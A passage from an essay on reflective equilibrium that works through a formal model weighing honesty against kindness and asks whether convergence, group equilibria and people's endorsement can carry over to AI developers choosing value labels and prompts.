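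To make their example of seven abstract sentences concrete, suppose one is the principle that honesty comes first and another is the principle that kindness comes first. The other five are judgements about cases, and the person accepts all five at first. Honesty requires her to admit a mistake at work, tell a patient about a grim prognosis and tell a friend that her good essay is good, and it forbids praising a dull wedding speech. Kindness requires her to praise the essay and the speech and visit a sick neighbour, and it forbids telling the patient. She can't accept both principles, because they conflict over the patient and the speech.

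| Judgement | At the start | After one round | Final state | Equally good final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit a mistake at work | Yes | Yes | No view | Yes |
| Tell the patient | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tell the friend her essay is good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Praise the speech | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visit the neighbour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No view |
| Principles | None | Kindness first; admit mistakes | Kindness first | Honesty first |

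In the first round, she adopts two principles and changes her mind about the patient. In the second, she drops the principle about mistakes because one principle is simpler than two, and then drops the judgement about mistakes because her theory no longer covers it. The result scores 0.992. Keeping that judgement as an exception would have scored 0.991, so she would have kept it if faithfulness had a little more weight. Keeping all five judgements and making each one a principle would have scored only 0.82.

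The choice of weights therefore determines how much of a person's outlook the method preserves. Beisbart and colleagues connect this to an old dispute over whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative, since giving faithfulness more weight makes it more conservative. They leave open who should set the weights. A person who sets them herself gets less definite guidance from the method, while a developer who sets them decides how far people's own judgements should yield to simple principles.

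ICM's score has no term like faithfulness. A developer could add one that rewards labels for agreeing with answers people have given, so that those answers would influence the labels without being fixed. This would make the search more like reflective equilibrium, but people would have to supply the answers, and the result would still need their acceptance.

Narrow equilibrium can also leave out good reasons for treating cases differently. The person may have had such a reason for distinguishing the patient from the wedding speech. If the list had included the principle "be honest when people need the truth in order to act, and otherwise be kind", and that principle implied all five judgements, she could have kept them all and scored a perfect 1. But the list is fixed, so she can't add a new principle. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that they model narrow equilibrium, and suggest representing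 background theories as extra constraints on what counts as consistent.

### Do different starting points converge?

The person in the table can reach either of two final states with the same score. The two states differ on the patient and the speech, and which one the person reaches depends on a random choice at the first step. So even one person's starting judgements may not determine a single equilibrium. This is the objection that many incompatible systems are equally coherent, applied to someone's own values.

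Beisbart and colleagues tried three other sets of initial commitments, and all three led to the same theory, called "honesty first" here. In one of them, the person began by accepting the kindness principle but gave it up because honesty covered more of her other judgements. With only two broad principles on the list, though, few outcomes were possible.

They also ran 500 simulations with random starting commitments. In 95% of them, the process reached a state with the highest possible score for that starting point. In three quarters of those, the final theory accounted for all the person's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. These results don't show whether people who start with different commitments end up agreeing.

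Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated whether a community converges when each member reaches a reflective equilibrium. Every agent in their model was guaranteed to reach one, and they placed numerous constraints on how the agents deliberated. Even so, the community seldom settled on a small number of equilibria. Qiu and colleagues, who survey this research, describe the agents as simple classifiers and point out that such models use highly simplified beliefs, usually without learning. The simulations therefore can't show how often real people would agree, but they give a reason not to assume that a group will converge just because each member has become coherent.

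Defenders of reflective equilibrium have mostly accepted that there may be more than one equilibrium. Rawls acknowledged that even a single person might have several, and that the course of her reflection could affect which one she reaches. Scanlon suggests comparing two equilibria step by step to find where they diverged. One person may have overlooked a principle or given up a judgement too quickly. If neither can find a mistake, both views may be equally justified, which Scanlon regards as pluralism, not relativism.

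That is a reasonable answer for two philosophers who disagree, but a developer can't use it to decide which of the two sets of values to put in a prompt. Starting from a person's own judgements narrows the choice. The random killer and the honest doctor won't easily reach the same equilibrium, and someone is unlikely to reach one that contradicts almost everything she believed. But this depends on knowing what she believed at the start, and a search that consults nobody doesn't have that information.

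### Whose equilibrium?

Personas such as "Republican" and "Brazilian" refer to groups, while reflective equilibrium is usually something one person reaches. Rawls later hoped that people with different religious and moral outlooks could each accept the same political principles for their own reasons. If they did, they could all endorse a set of value examples that followed those principles. But he hoped for this agreement only on political principles, not on preferences for concise answers or beliefs about whether mothers and fathers approach parenting differently.

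Other philosophers have involved the public more directly, some through surveys. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response. Alice Baderin proposes using the public's judgements about particular cases but not their theories, since most people may not have theories of their own. The philosopher then makes the adjustments and may reject a public judgement, but a philosopher who keeps refusing to adapt the theory is not seriously taking part.

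Baderin's version is probably the closest to what a developer could do with value examples. People would label cases, and a developer or model would look for a coherent set of labels that kept most of theirs. But the developer or model would be revising other people's judgements. The result would be the developer's equilibrium unless the developer returned the revised labels to those people and asked which changes they accept.

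A group may have no single equilibrium, even if every member has reached one. Private reflection would not resolve the contradictory majorities on taxes and defence, because none of the three voters has an inconsistency to remove. They would have to discuss the matter and change their minds, or agree on a way to settle it.

It is also debatable how coherent a person's values must be for her to endorse them. Some philosophers reject the search for general principles in ethics, and François Schroeter argues that making one's vague moral ideas more precise is valuable even if the process never reaches a stable end. A person might know that her views on honesty and kindness conflict, fail to find a principle that reconciles them, and stand by both. On Rawls's account she hasn't finished reflecting, but on a looser account she endorses both views and the conflict between them.

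If endorsing a judgement means accepting it after one's own reflection, and reflection has to remove conflicts, then a set of labels that someone fully endorses will be coherent. But a coherent set isn't necessarily one that anyone endorses. A coherent set labelled "Republican" might be what one Republican would accept after long thought, what a newspaper columnist imagines Republicans believe, or something that nobody has ever accepted. The labels could be identical in all three cases, and they become people's own only if those people consider them and say that they agree.
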